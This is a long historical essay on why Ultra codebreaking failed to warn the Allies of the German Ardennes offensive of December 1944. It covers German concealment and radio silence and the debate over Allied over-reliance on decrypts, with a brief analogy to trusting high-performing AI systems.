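# The 1944 Ardennes surprise and Allied trust in Ultra

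## Ultra and the attack of 16 December 1944

On 16 December 1944 three German armies attacked through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in southern Belgium and Luxembourg where the American line was thinnest. The fighting, which Americans call the Battle of the Bulge, lasted until late January 1945. The attack surprised Allied commanders, although their codebreakers had been reading many of Germany's most secret radio messages for years. The Allies called the intelligence from those messages Ultra.

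Historians disagree about why Ultra did not prevent the surprise. Some think the Allies relied on it too much, while others think they misread it. Still others blame a general belief that Germany was finished, or failures of command and reporting. The case is also relevant to how far people should trust an AI system that has performed very well when an adversary can learn where it fails.

### From German radio to Allied headquarters

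Most Ultra came from Enigma, a portable cipher machine whose rotors and plugs replaced each letter of a message with another. Only an operator with the same settings could turn the result back into German. In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992), a Bletchley Park veteran who became an official historian of British intelligence, distinguishes this traffic from a faster teleprinter cipher. German armies and the formations below them used Enigma, while the teleprinter links ran between Berlin and the higher commands and carried more strategic messages, including orders and statements of intention.

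Ultra could cover only messages that Allied listening stations heard. Deutsch points out in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* that signals between two points inside Germany could be too weak or garbled to copy. Messages sent by landline never reached the listening stations. Hinsley notes that the German forces in the west still used landlines until the end of 1943, so the planners of the Normandy invasion had no Ultra on whether Germany would reinforce France beyond what the Allies could handle.

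Cryptanalysts at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre north-west of London, then had to recover the settings, helped by electromechanical machines that ran through the possibilities. Each German network had its own key, so breaking one did not allow them to read the others. The time needed varied widely. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, cites a message that the Allies intercepted on 26 October 1939 and could not read until 17 January 1940. By June 1942 Bletchley was reading the main keys of Rommel's army in Africa with an average delay of 24 hours.

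The deciphered messages, or decrypts, went next to Hut 3, which handled German army and air force traffic. Many arrived with gaps. Officers translated them, looked up units and places in card indexes with hundreds of thousands of entries, and drafted a signal in English. They followed strict rules to separate fact from guesswork. If a place name was corrupt and the officer thought it was Dreux, he wrote "slight", "fair" or "strong indications Dreux", and he put the word "Comment" before any remark of his own. Hut 3 reported facts and left it to others to estimate what the enemy would do.

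General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote to General Dwight Eisenhower on 15 March 1944 to set out how American headquarters would receive these signals. A US Army study in the records of the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, describes how the system worked in practice. It draws on reports that officers in the system wrote after the German surrender. Bletchley radioed each signal, in a fresh cipher, to a Special Liaison Unit, a small and mostly British detachment at the receiving headquarters. The larger headquarters had cipher machines, while armies had only one-time pads, sheets of random key used for only one message. The pads were safer, but a machine station could handle at least three times as much traffic with the same staff.

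The unit delivered signals four times a day, and urgent ones at once, to an American officer called an Ultra representative. About 28 men held such posts in Europe. Most had been lawyers, and only two were regular soldiers. The representative worked alone in a private tent or van, signed for each message, marked its contents on his maps, then destroyed it or gave it back. He briefed the commanding general and the few staff officers with clearance for fifteen to thirty minutes each day, usually in the morning. Corps staffs, one level below an army, generally had no clearance. Armies received a narrower selection of signals than army groups, and the study describes a "chronic hunger" at army level for news of other fronts.

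Nobody could act on a decrypt in a way that might reveal the source. A staff that wanted to bomb a target known from Ultra first had to find it by other means, such as aerial reconnaissance. In Normandy, for example, a captured fighter pilot told his interrogators that his unit flew from near Essay. The intelligence officer of an American fighter wing, who had no clearance for Ultra, knew of no airfield there but knew of one at Lessay, and recommended bombing it at once. The Ultra representative at the headquarters above him remembered a decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay and Lonrai, and another showing that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay. He had the attack on Lessay cancelled and sent aircraft to photograph the area the pilot had described. The photographs showed both airfields and a third that had not appeared in Ultra, and bombers hit all three the next day.

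Representatives thought this kind of service more valuable than the occasional direct tip. The NSA study calls Ultra "the guide and the censor" to conclusions from other intelligence, because staffs used it to pick the true reports out of a mass of prisoner statements, agents' stories and photographs. A gap in Ultra could therefore also affect how a staff judged its other intelligence.

### Magic and the ambassador in Berlin

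Magic was the intelligence the Americans obtained by deciphering Japanese traffic. Under an agreement of 17 May 1943, the United States took the main responsibility for Japanese ciphers and Britain for German and Italian ones (Hilles, *The Origin and Development of 3-US*, a 1945 history of Hut 3's American section). For the war in Europe, the most important Japanese source was Baron Hiroshi Oshima, the ambassador in Berlin, who reported to Tokyo on his conversations with Hitler and other German leaders.

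In a letter of 27 September 1944, which the NSA has since declassified, Marshall called Oshima's reports "our main basis of information regarding Hitler's intentions in Europe". He was writing to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, to persuade him not to reveal during the campaign that the United States had been reading Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor. Japan was still using those codes. A decrypt from a panzer division might show where the division was going, but Hitler explained the purpose of his plans to Oshima, his ally's ambassador, who reported it in a cipher that the Americans could read.

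The source was also easy to lose. Marshall told Dewey that agents of the OSS, the American wartime intelligence agency, had searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the army. In response, Japan changed its military attaché code worldwide, and more than a year later American codebreakers had still not broken the new one.

Two officers in Hut 3's American section sifted the diplomatic traffic for field commanders. In the second part of his history, Hilles puts the main diplomatic series at about fifty messages a day, of which perhaps one was worth signalling. Eisenhower's intelligence chief also received the full text of selected political messages for Eisenhower himself. Much of the material was trivial or wrong, but Hilles credits Oshima with the only clear statement that Germany would attempt something like the Ardennes offensive. It came in Oshima's report on his last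 talk with Hitler, which Hilles dates to August 1944. Hitler had spoken of November, and by Hilles's account the recipients did not take the warning very seriously.

### Why commanders trusted Ultra

By the autumn of 1944 commanders had seen Ultra prove right many times, in ways they could check. Before the Normandy landings the Allies estimated that Germany had 58 divisions in the west, and Hinsley finds only two operationally important errors in their estimate of which divisions these were and where they stood. On 12 June decrypts warned the US First Army of a counter-attack near Carentan in time for it to drive the Germans back. In August, according to Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019), Hitler radioed the order to continue a failing attack in Normandy, because he no longer trusted the landlines after the attempt on his life in July. American staffs that were new to Ultra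 quickly learned its worth. When the US Ninth Army besieged Brest, its Ultra representative told the commander that estimates from other sources put the garrison 50 per cent too low, and within a week a count of prisoners proved him right.

Ultra had also failed, most famously before Rommel's first offensive in North Africa. In early 1941 the British knew from decrypts that Rommel had orders to wait until May before attacking, but he attacked in March and had reached the Egyptian frontier by mid-April. Deutsch attributes the surprise to Rommel's headstrong character, since the decrypts gave his orders accurately and he ignored them. Hinsley attributes it to a gap in the decrypts, since Bletchley's Enigma decrypts at the time came only from the air force. The two explanations are compatible, because with army traffic the British might have seen Rommel preparing to disobey.

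The British briefly wondered whether the Germans had discovered Ultra and were feeding them false messages. That fear faded, and Deutsch later called Ultra the one source that the Allies never had serious reason to suspect the Germans of using to deceive them. By his count, the only German attacks to surprise the Western Allies after the summer of 1940 were some of Rommel's and the one in the Ardennes. In commanders' experience, Ultra had given warning far more often than it had failed to.

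### The front in early December

The Allies were preparing a drive to the Rhine. Pogue (1954), in *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes how they massed their forces north and south of the Ardennes and left only VIII Corps, under General Troy Middleton, to hold some seventy miles between them. Eisenhower warned of "a nasty little Kasserine", after the pass in Tunisia where German armour had broken through American troops in 1943, but he left the troops where they were. General Omar Bradley accepted the risk so that he could attack in strength elsewhere. The Germans had come through the Ardennes in 1870 and 1940, but the hills and poor roads made a winter attack there look unlikely.

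Eisenhower commanded three army groups from SHAEF, the supreme headquarters for north-west Europe. Bradley's 12th Army Group, in the centre, had nearly three quarters of a million men on a 230-mile front. From north to south, it contained the Ninth, First and Third US Armies, and VIII Corps belonged to First Army. Every headquarters had an intelligence staff, and the Americans used the term G-2 for both the staff and its chief officer.

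| Headquarters | Commander | Intelligence chief | Place in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAEF | Gen. Dwight Eisenhower | Maj. Gen. Kenneth Strong (British) | Whole front |
| 21 Army Group | Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery | Brig. Edgar Williams (British) | North, mainly British and Canadian |
| 12th Army Group | Lt. Gen. Omar Bradley | Brig. Gen. Edwin Sibert | Centre |
| First Army | Lt. Gen. Courtney Hodges | Col. Benjamin Dickson | From the Aachen area south through the Ardennes |
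| Third Army | Lt. Gen. George Patton | Col. Oscar Koch | South of the Ardennes |

These five intelligence chiefs had access to Ultra, and Sibert had a special section for combining it with other evidence, as two of its officers reported (Murnane and Orr 1945). The chiefs also issued written estimates to readers not cleared for Ultra, so these estimates had to omit or disguise it.

The American staffs were newer to intelligence work than the British. *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World* (Robarge, 2023) quotes two generals on the army's pre-war neglect of intelligence. Eisenhower recalled having few men who could analyse the information that came in, and Bradley remembered that G-2 had become, at some posts, "the dumping ground for officers ill-suited to line command".

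### The attack and its cost

Hitler conceived the offensive in the first half of September 1944, and on 13 September he ordered the formation of Sixth Panzer Army to carry it out. The plan called for 29 or 30 divisions to break through the Ardennes, cross the river Meuse and reach the Belgian port of Antwerp. That would cut off and destroy the Allied forces north of a line from Antwerp through Brussels to Bastogne. His field commanders doubted that they had the strength. Field Marshal Walter Model, who was to lead the attack, argued into December for a smaller pincer movement around Aachen, but Hitler refused. The Germans concealed their preparations with a cover story and a radio ban.

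The assault began early on 16 December. Sixth Panzer Army attacked in the north towards the Meuse near Liège, and Fifth Panzer Army in the centre towards St Vith and Bastogne, while Seventh Army covered the southern flank. They drove back five American divisions. Communications broke down so badly that Bradley's headquarters still had no report of an attack more than four hours after it began, and at its 9.15 briefing the operations officer announced no change on the VIII Corps front. Bradley was at SHAEF that afternoon when the news reached him. He and Eisenhower sent two armoured divisions towards the breach at once, and the next day SHAEF alerted its only reserve on the Continent, two airborne divisions that were refitting at Reims.

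The Germans had hoped to cross the Meuse by the end of the second day. Stubborn defence near Monschau and in front of St Vith prevented this, and the 101st Airborne Division and part of an armoured division held the road junction at Bastogne. Eisenhower met his commanders at Verdun on 19 December and decided to counter-attack from the south, for which Patton turned six divisions north. The German spearhead stopped a few miles short of the Meuse on 24 December. By the end of January the Allies had pushed the front back to roughly where it had been.

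The US Army's final casualty report lists about 105,000 American battle casualties, including about 19,000 dead, for the Ardennes-Alsace campaign, which also covers a separate German attack in Alsace in January. For the Ardennes alone, US Army histories put American casualties at between 75,000 and 81,000. British losses were about 1,400. Estimates of German losses range from about 80,000 to 100,000.

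### A secret until the 1970s

Pogue's chapter reviews what each headquarters had predicted but does not mention Ultra. It lists the Allies' sources as air reconnaissance, captured documents, prisoners, patrols and a few agents, and says that once on German soil they lost "certain other types of intelligence". That phrase may refer to Ultra, but Pogue could not have said more in print. Hinsley describes the same problem across the literature, where the standard histories and memoirs already include Ultra's effects on events without naming it as the cause.

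The secret did leak once, when the congressional committee on Pearl Harbor published Marshall's letters to Dewey after the war. Marshall had begged the committee to cut the references to German codes, and Time reported that the Germans now knew the Allies had read their messages. Historians almost entirely ignored the leak. David Kahn's large history of codebreaking, published in 1967, recorded no Western success against Enigma. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, told much of the story in 1973 in a French book that few people in Britain or America read, and F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* made it a sensation the following year.

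Books from before 1974 therefore judge the intelligence officers of December 1944 without one of the officers' main sources. Now that the archives are open, historians can establish what Bletchley sent and when it arrived, but Hinsley warns that few people wrote down at the time what they thought of it. Headquarters destroyed or returned their copies of the signals, and Pogue found few if any records of the conferences at which intelligence chiefs briefed their generals.

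## How Germany hid the offensive

Hitler's staff first planned to bring 38 divisions, with their artillery, rocket brigades and supplies, into the country between the Rhine and the American line. By early December they had cut the number to about 30. If the Allies noticed the build-up, they could halt one of their own offensives and send the troops to the Ardennes. The Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge* reproduces the chapter on these preparations from Hugh Cole's official US Army history. By Cole's account, Germany had neither the divisions nor the supplies to hide the build-up in the usual way, by launching large attacks elsewhere.

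Germany also had to keep the secret longer than Hitler intended. On 10 November he set 27 November as the date for completing the concentration of forces. But Allied attacks pinned down divisions that should have been refitting, and the approach marches used more fuel than the quartermasters had expected, so the attack was delayed until 16 December.

German staffs copied their plans for moving and hiding artillery from the offensive of March 1918, which had surprised the Allies. Their first security order for the Ardennes restated a directive that Hitler had issued on 11 January 1940, before the attack on France. The 1940 attack had nearly been ruined when a plane carrying two officers with the attack plan made a forced landing in Belgium. In 1944, liaison officers who knew the plan could not travel by air.

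### Who knew the plan

Hitler personally named the officers who could share the secret. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt was commander-in-chief in the west, and Model's Army Group B served under him. At each of their headquarters, the officers in on the secret were the commander, his chief of staff, his operations and supply officers, and one aide. Each of them signed at least one statement accepting death as the penalty for a breach of security. Rundstedt's staff left the offensive out of their regular secret war diary and kept a separate one for it without using a typist. Liaison officers carried messages between headquarters while military and Gestapo agents watched them, and monitors listened to the telephone and teleprinter lines around the clock.

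On 5 November General Alfred Jodl, operations chief of the German armed forces high command, issued the main order on deception and secrecy. *German Deception in the Ardennes*, a US Army War College paper (Deming 1989), reprints it in translation. Jodl had eight copies made and forbade Rundstedt's headquarters and Army Group B to circulate it further. Other headquarters received only the extracts they needed.

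Most of the commanders who would lead the attack learned of it late. Pogue, in *The Ardennes Campaign*, a talk he gave at the NSA in 1980, said that some did not know their objectives or the size of the force until a week beforehand. Until then they believed that the high command was saving its reserves to defend the Ruhr and the Palatinate. Several could not understand why it held those reserves back while the battle near Aachen was reaching its climax. Commanders who did not know about the offensive could not reveal it in messages that Ultra might decrypt, and those who believed that Germany was preparing to defend the Rhine would repeat this in good faith.

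Deming also claims that Hitler kept Rundstedt uninformed until the last possible moment, and that the Allies were therefore watching a commander who did not know the plan. This is hard to accept, because Deming's own appendix shows that the first copy of Jodl's order went to Rundstedt's chief of staff six weeks before the attack. Cole also counts Rundstedt among those who knew. Hitler did begin planning in September without Rundstedt, who later argued for a smaller operation. The Allies' mistake was to believe that Rundstedt, a cautious professional, was deciding what the German army would do.

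### Hiding the troops in the Eifel

The Eifel, the wooded upland on the German side of the border, was good country for hiding an army. Its villages were too small to interest Allied airmen, but together they could hold a large force. Troops moved into them only at night. According to EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025), a page on a military-history website, even a lone soldier was not allowed to walk the streets in daylight, and nobody was allowed to light a cooking fire. Special detachments patrolled the area to check the size of vehicle parks and could dismiss a commander on the spot.

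Jodl's order dealt with the small signs that could reveal a new unit. Generals and staff officers from outside the sector had to cover their insignia and the red stripes on their trousers. Units that arrived after 10 November were not allowed to show their identification signs until the day of the attack. Guns already in the line had to keep firing at their normal rate, while new batteries could not fire, even to find their range. Each army in Army Group B received camouflage officers who could divert any daytime traffic visible from the air or ground.

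The planners also worried about deserters. They cleared the forward units of men whose loyalty they doubted, mainly ethnic Germans from outside Germany's old borders, and Hitler demanded a daily report on desertions. Rundstedt's headquarters recorded only five desertions on the Western Front in the first twelve days of December.

Army Group B also gave its armoured units false names, but an alert intelligence officer who saw the list could have guessed many of the units' real numbers. The 2nd SS Panzer Division became "Zweibrücken", a town whose name begins with the German word for "two", and the 116th Panzer Division became "Hundertmark", or "hundred marks".

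A change of armies on the Roer, the river east of Aachen, misled the Allies more seriously. In the second week of December, Allied staffs identified the German Fifteenth Army on the front where Fifth Panzer Army had been fighting, and concluded that Fifth Panzer Army had withdrawn to rest. On 12 December, Bradley's headquarters judged that the army's tired divisions were between Cologne and Koblenz. Four days later, Fifth Panzer Army attacked in the centre of the Ardennes.

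German concealment in the Eifel kept the Americans from identifying most of the divisions assembling there. Cole finds that before 16 December the American division just north of VIII Corps had identified only three of the twelve German divisions assembling in front of it, and VIII Corps had identified four out of ten.

### The cover story

The force was too large to cross the Rhine unnoticed, so Jodl provided a cover story for what the Allies would see. According to his order, the German high command expected a heavy Allied attack towards Cologne and Bonn before the end of the year. It was assembling two groups to strike the flanks of the Allied breakthrough, one north-west of Cologne and the other in the Eifel. German staffs had to make the northern group look larger than it was and hide the growth of the southern one.

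Sixth Panzer Army played the main part in the deception. Its headquarters supposedly stayed north-west of Cologne, and four of its armoured divisions did assemble there. Trains unloaded in daylight, engineers repaired roads with little attempt at camouflage, and extra anti-aircraft guns fired so heavily that Allied airmen were bound to notice. From 20 November the Germans also simulated a new army in the north, the Twenty-Fifth, with ten divisions on paper, including some that belonged to Sixth Panzer Army. Neutrals and double agents passed the story to the Allies. The real assault troops were to slip south into the Eifel at the last moment, and Jodl instructed Rundstedt to keep columns marching in the area they had left.

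The armour needed better roads through the Eifel, but road crews there would attract attention if nobody was repairing roads elsewhere. The Germans therefore worked on roads discreetly in the Eifel and openly farther north.

Allied staffs had good reason to believe this story, and much of it was true. The US First and Ninth Armies were attacking east of Aachen, towards the Rhine, and Germany would naturally put its best armour in their path. The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, lay ahead of them, and the land between the Roer and the Rhine suited tanks. The Germans also held the dams on the upper Roer, so they could wait for American troops to cross the river, flood the valley behind them and then counter-attack. In his estimate of 10 December, which Deming reprints, Colonel Dickson of First Army predicted almost exactly this, an "all-out counterattack" between Roermond and Schleiden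 once the main American force had crossed. The front of the real attack began roughly at the southern end of that stretch.

Since the autumn, new German divisions had gained some experience opposite VIII Corps in the Ardennes and then moved on, so American staffs treated each new arrival as a unit in transit. The Americans were using the sector in the same way. Reconnaissance pilots reported trains loaded with Tiger tanks near Euskirchen, on a line that ran north-west towards the Roer but also had a branch south into the Eifel. The Allies took strict German orders to save petrol as a sign that supplies were nearly exhausted, but Pogue points out that the Germans were saving it for the attack.

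Cole thinks it is impossible to say how much the display near Cologne added to the deception, because Allied attention was fixed on the north anyway. The Allied staffs' differing estimates of where Sixth Panzer Army was support his caution. Bradley's headquarters thought it might be around Bielefeld, well east of the Rhine. First Army put it somewhere between the Roer and the Rhine, Third Army between Düsseldorf and Cologne, and on 10 December SHAEF had nothing "beyond vague rumours". If the Allies had picked up everything the Germans staged, they should have agreed on the army's location. They agreed only on its purpose, which they could have worked out from their own plans.

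Lieutenant Colonel Adolph Rosengarten, the Ultra representative at First Army, wrote after the war that the enemy "had no cover plan to mislead us". Deming cites Jodl's order to show that there was one. Rosengarten had spent the autumn reading German signals for an army that expected a counter-attack on the Roer, and the cover story may have matched that expectation too well for him to recognise it as an invention.

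The Germans combined secrecy with a cover story. Night marches and forests hid most of the evidence of the offensive, and the cover story explained what the Allies still saw. When pilots correctly reported tanks on trains near Euskirchen, for example, Allied staffs concluded that they were bound for the Roer. Unexplained sightings would have given analysts a reason to look for more, and the cover story would have failed if enough evidence against it had got through.

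### What Bletchley heard on the radio

The Germans also used radio both to conceal and to mislead. Cole describes a radio blackout over the Eifel that exempted only the units already facing the Americans, while the Germans increased their traffic in the north to match the troops on display there. To keep the silence from being noticed, Jodl instructed Rundstedt to leave the general pattern of traffic unchanged. From 20 November, Rundstedt was also to let the enemy gather, in a "prudent and inconspicuous way", that an army of eight to ten divisions was north-west of Cologne.

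Bletchley's traffic analysts still noticed the change. They studied who transmitted, when and how much, so they did not need to read the messages. In the summer of 1945 they wrote the *Sixta History*, a technical account of their work. The blogger siginthistorian (2025), a former historian of Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, prints its passage on the Ardennes in *Records and Memory*.

The analysts mapped German radio as a set of networks, each with a control station and several outstations, which roughly followed the chain of command. Traffic in the west had been very low since October. Rundstedt's headquarters evidently wanted as little radio as possible, and the analysts recorded these changes:

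| Date in 1944 | Change in German radio traffic |
|---|---|
| 13 October | Order for silence in the area of Army Group G, south of the Ardennes, to cover the transfer of Fifth Panzer Army |
| 6 November | Forward network falls almost silent and passes only one message on 9 November |
| 7 November | Army Group B's main supply network carries its last traffic for some time |
| 9 November | Order for silence among certain static units under Rundstedt, perhaps extending to all forward links |
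| 10 November | Army Group B's main operational network stops |
| About 15 November | The same operational network resumes |
| 28 November | A new network appears for Sixth Panzer Army |
| By 1 December | The supply network and two further operational networks are active |

In early November, the Germans also withdrew a book of call signs that had assigned each unit a numbered row. According to an outline declassified by the NSA, analysts could often use the book to work out the German order of battle without breaking a cipher. It had been especially useful for following mobile formations.

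Low traffic also made it harder to read the messages that the Germans did send. To recover a day's Enigma settings, the codebreakers relied on cribs, passages of text that they could guess, and fewer messages gave them fewer chances to find one. In November they broke Bantam, the main army Enigma key in the west, only three times. If each break opened one day's traffic, they could not read Bantam messages on about nine days in ten. The *Sixta History* concludes that army decrypts therefore contained no indication of the offensive. Decrypts from other German services did contain clues, but historians dispute their meaning.

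In retrospect, the analysts thought the radio silences had been a kind of warning, since they suggested that the Germans wanted to hide something. They explained the new networks of late November as Army Group B testing its links for the attack. Both judgements owe a good deal to hindsight, as the analysts admit with the phrase "in view of later events". Twice earlier that autumn, a day's silence had meant only that a formation was moving. Some of the new traffic may also have been part of the German display, which began in the same fortnight.

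Neil Webster, who helped write the 1945 account, told a more dramatic story about forty years later. He remembered reading a message that set up a network for all the armoured divisions and ordered them to stay silent except for keying too brief for anyone to take a bearing. Listeners then heard only the new call signs and a little keying. Webster's unit thought it looked like preparation for a counter-offensive but decided not to tell Hut 3. He wrote from memory, after talking to former colleagues and without access to the records, and the 1945 account mentions no such message. The earlier account is more reliable on what Bletchley read, though the listeners may well have heard the keying.

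The *Sixta History* also recommends that staffs who advise commanders on the basis of decrypts be told when traffic has dropped or the codebreakers have lost a key, because either can leave their information incomplete. siginthistorian sees a touch of blame-shifting in this, since traffic analysts ranked low at Bletchley and could pass the blame upwards. The recommendation was still sound, because an army headquarters that received few signals about the Eifel could not tell from the signals alone whether there was little activity there or Bletchley could no longer detect it.

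The British later studied how the pattern of German air force traffic had changed before the Ardennes, hoping to recognise the signs of an offensive in a future war. They normally destroyed old intercept logs after a few months, but they kept a batch of this traffic from after D-Day for analysts to use.

Geography helped hide the offensive as much as orders did. By autumn the German armies had fallen back to their own frontier, where they could use the home landline network and needed radio much less than they had in Normandy.

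### Did the Germans know about Ultra?

Germany's use of radio silence, couriers and landlines does not show whether its generals knew that the Allies were reading Enigma, since careful generals would be expected to take the same precautions even if they had no idea. The comparison with AI depends partly on whether they knew. An adversary who has found a system's blind spot can use it again whenever he likes, while one who escaped notice by accident may give himself away the next time.

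According to HistoryNet, Hitler took unprecedented precautions because he had an intuition that somebody had compromised German security. Such an intuition is hard to document, but suspicion of Enigma left extensive records, which Meyer examines in *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret study for the NSA.

In 1939 the Germans captured documents in Poland that included decrypts of their own messages. They learned that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma before the war, though not how, so they changed the procedure for sending message settings and increased the number of plugged letter pairs on the machine from six to ten. Some years later two Polish officers in a prison camp at Hamburg confirmed the prewar codebreaking. German investigators decided that the Poles had read some traffic before the war and that there was no current threat.

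In August 1943 the Abwehr, German military intelligence, forwarded a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats as they were sent. The German navy blamed radar and treason instead. Secrecy within the German services made it harder to combine such reports. Apparently the navy never heard about the Polish evidence, and the high command's cipher experts never heard about the agent in Washington.

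By 1944 the German army's own specialists had come close to the truth about Enigma's weakness. Meyer quotes an army high command war diary in which they concluded that a large machine could recover Enigma settings in certain cases, such as when several messages shared the same settings. They worried most that a treacherous cipher clerk might choose settings that gave away the day's key. Major General Gimmler, who was responsible for cipher security across the armed forces, held conferences from November 1944 to January 1945 where officers worried that the machine had not changed during the war. They ordered 12,000 improved rotors, which were nearly complete when Germany surrendered.

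Even so, the officers at those conferences did not act as if they knew about Ultra. Gimmler recommended sending the most secret material by reliable courier or cipher teleprinter. Bletchley was reading the teleprinter cipher too, and Meyer finds that the Germans never lost confidence in it. They also kept Enigma in service. Meyer concludes that they apparently never learned about Ultra, since they never made the simple changes that would have made the traffic unreadable.

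The Germans also had reason to keep radio silence before an attack because they had learned from intercepting enemy radio how much it gives away even when nobody can read the messages. General Albert Praun, who became the army's chief signal officer in 1944, puts the number of German troops listening to enemy radio near the end of the war at about 12,000 in *German Radio Intelligence*. During the Czech crisis of May 1938, he recalls, one unusual transmission from Prague and a sudden change of frequencies and call signs were enough for a German listening company to report mobilisation within two and a half hours. On the second day of the invasion of the Soviet Union, the Germans detected a Soviet armoured force east of Lvov from tuning signals and brief check calls. Praun calls it "a grave mistake" that the Poles in 1939 had not kept radio silence where their troops were assembling.

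During the Ardennes battle, German listeners also learned the composition and marching speed of American units from their radio traffic as they moved to the front, and could calculate when resistance would stiffen. Officers with experience of such interception had reason to order radio silence in the Eifel even without knowing that the Allies were reading Enigma.

The planning documents also suggest ordinary caution rather than doubts about Enigma. The artillery plans dated from 1918, before the German army had Enigma, and the security directive was from early 1940, when hardly any German officer doubted the machine. Jodl's radio clauses dealt with how much traffic the enemy would hear and where it came from. Those precautions make sense against any enemy with receivers and direction-finders.

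The evidence indicates that the Germans suspected the Allies could sometimes obtain Enigma keys, chiefly through treason or capture, but did not know that Bletchley was routinely reading their traffic. It is less clear how far this suspicion shaped the Ardennes orders. Meyer records that the Germans sent the operational orders by courier and also imposed radio silence, but he cites no document in which a planner gives doubts about Enigma as the reason. He also warns that the army's signals-intelligence organisation vanished at the end of the war before Allied teams could reach its papers. When the Allies questioned senior officers after the war, the officers denied having had any doubts about Enigma, but their wartime papers show that they had some.

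According to HistoryNet, decrypts pointed to fuel and ammunition moving into the region behind the Ardennes. This is the strongest sign that the Germans did not know about Ultra, since officers who knew would hardly have reported such movements by radio in ciphers that Bletchley could read.

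## The view that the Allies relied too much on Ultra

General Bradley wrote in his 1983 autobiography, *A General's Life*, that the Allies were surprised because his intelligence officers relied "far too heavily on Ultra" and neglected their other sources. He wrote that they considered it "virtually infallible", although it worked only on radio messages and the German army could by then send more of its messages over secure landlines. He added that apparently nobody in intelligence had thought that the Germans could prepare an operation in complete radio and telephone silence. Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, quotes this passage and disputes every part of it.

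Pogue came to much the same view as Bradley. In his 1980 talk at the NSA he blamed "undue reliance on intercept material", which he thought had made people forget how to use conventional intelligence. The reasoning that the two men attribute to the staffs is short:

1. When the Germans prepared large operations in the past, Ultra usually gave warning.
2. In the autumn of 1944 no decrypt announced a German offensive in the west.
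3. Therefore no offensive was coming.

The conclusion also assumes that Bletchley was as able to detect an offensive in December 1944 as it had been in Normandy. A busy officer could easily take this for granted, but landlines, the radio ban and the mostly unread army key had made Bletchley less able to detect one.

### Why silence seemed reassuring

Commanders had relied on the absence of warnings in Ultra before, with good results. Two days after the Allies landed in southern France in August 1944, decrypts showed that the Germans were withdrawing. The commander of the US Seventh Army wanted to pursue them, but German troops in the Maritime Alps might strike his right flank and threaten his supply lines. According to the NSA study of the Ultra representatives, no decrypt suggested anything but a defensive attitude there. He correctly took this as evidence that his flank was safe and pursued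 the Germans. He gave fuel and vehicles priority over other cargo and sent an infantry division to reinforce a column already deep in the German rear. Together they blocked the escape route at Montélimar. The German Nineteenth Army fought its way out but lost all its heavy equipment.

The representatives' duties encouraged the same habit. They had to "kill" any report that they knew from Ultra to be wrong, and they could veto or amend passages in the summaries that uncleared officers wrote for the corps. Van Doren records that the chief of the order-of-battle section at Bradley's headquarters, who also saw Ultra, used it to guide how other sources were interpreted and to hold back reports that contradicted it.

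These practices removed many errors. Early in 1945, for instance, agents kept reporting large German forces in the Colmar pocket, in Alsace. Decrypts contradicted them, and without that correction the Allies would have committed far more troops than they needed. But the practices didn't tell officers how to treat a report that the decrypts neither confirmed nor contradicted. An officer who had often seen Ultra refute agents and prisoners might well assume that such a report was wrong too.

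Shortly after the German surrender, at least one representative warned his successors against letting Ultra become "a neatly packaged replacement for tedious work with other evidence". He called this an easy error, brought on by inertia. The warning is valuable because he wrote it in secret, three decades before anyone could use Ultra as a public excuse. However, he was describing a general temptation of the job and did not connect it with the Ardennes.

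Pogue also compared the Ardennes with the next German attack, in Alsace on 31 December. Some Ultra was available before that attack, and the Allies were better prepared. This fits the view that they had come to depend on Ultra, but they had another reason to be ready, since every headquarters was watching for a second attack after 16 December.

### What the intelligence officers admitted

Some of the officers whom Bradley blamed seem to have agreed with him. Their remarks appear in an unsigned passage on War Room, a US Army War College website. The passage gives no references, so the wording is less certain than Bradley's. In it, Sibert describes signals intelligence as something "upon which we had come to rely too much". Rosengarten, the Ultra representative at First Army, recalls that the staffs ignored clues from other sources because Ultra had supplied none. Williams, Montgomery's intelligence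 chief, is quoted as saying "We had begun to learn that was the danger of Ultra", which makes better sense if he wrote "lean". The passage also quotes someone, perhaps Bradley, on a "fallacy that crept into our thinking", which was that a major counter-attack was impossible because Ultra had not forecast one.

If the quotations are accurate, they are stronger evidence than Bradley's statement, because he was criticising his subordinates and these men were criticising themselves. But over-reliance on Ultra was an easy fault to admit, because every headquarters had shared it and admitting it implied that Ultra had been an excellent source.

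Rosengarten's official report on Ultra at First Army, dated 21 May 1945, has a different emphasis. Howe's *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (2010) prints excerpts from the Ultra officers' reports, and Van Doren quotes Rosengarten's. Rosengarten wrote that the signals had "in the main" resolved rather than confused the question of what the enemy could do, but only when the staff combined them with every other source. He attributed the difficulties at First Army to Dickson's personality and limited influence among Hodges's senior staff.

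Sibert had offered Pogue another explanation long before Ultra became public. Before publishing his official history in 1954, Pogue sent the pages on the Ardennes to the intelligence chiefs concerned, and several were furious. Sibert asked about Pogue's security clearance and told him it was not high enough. He said that his staff had stopped getting some information they used to have, and that Pogue would not hold him responsible if he could explain. Sibert's wartime deputy, by then a senior CIA official, telephoned to confirm this. Pogue guessed that Sibert's staff had lost a network of spies.

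Pogue did not think this excused anyone. He told Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's former chief of staff and by then head of the CIA, that the intelligence chiefs had information they had not given to the commanders. Smith replied that they had been trying to outguess the Germans instead of asking what the Germans were capable of doing. Reading an enemy's orders for several years could well encourage that habit, since orders reveal intentions directly.

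Sibert's private explanation also raises a problem for the view that he relied too much on Ultra, because an officer who knows that a source has dried up has good reason to distrust its silence. Van Doren's chronology records that on 29 November Sibert's section sent a deputy to England "to find out more", without specifying about what. If the deputy went to ask why so little was coming through, then Bradley's staff knew about the gap more than two weeks before the attack. Alternatively, Sibert may have understood only afterwards how much he had lost.

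### Pogue's collation of the reports

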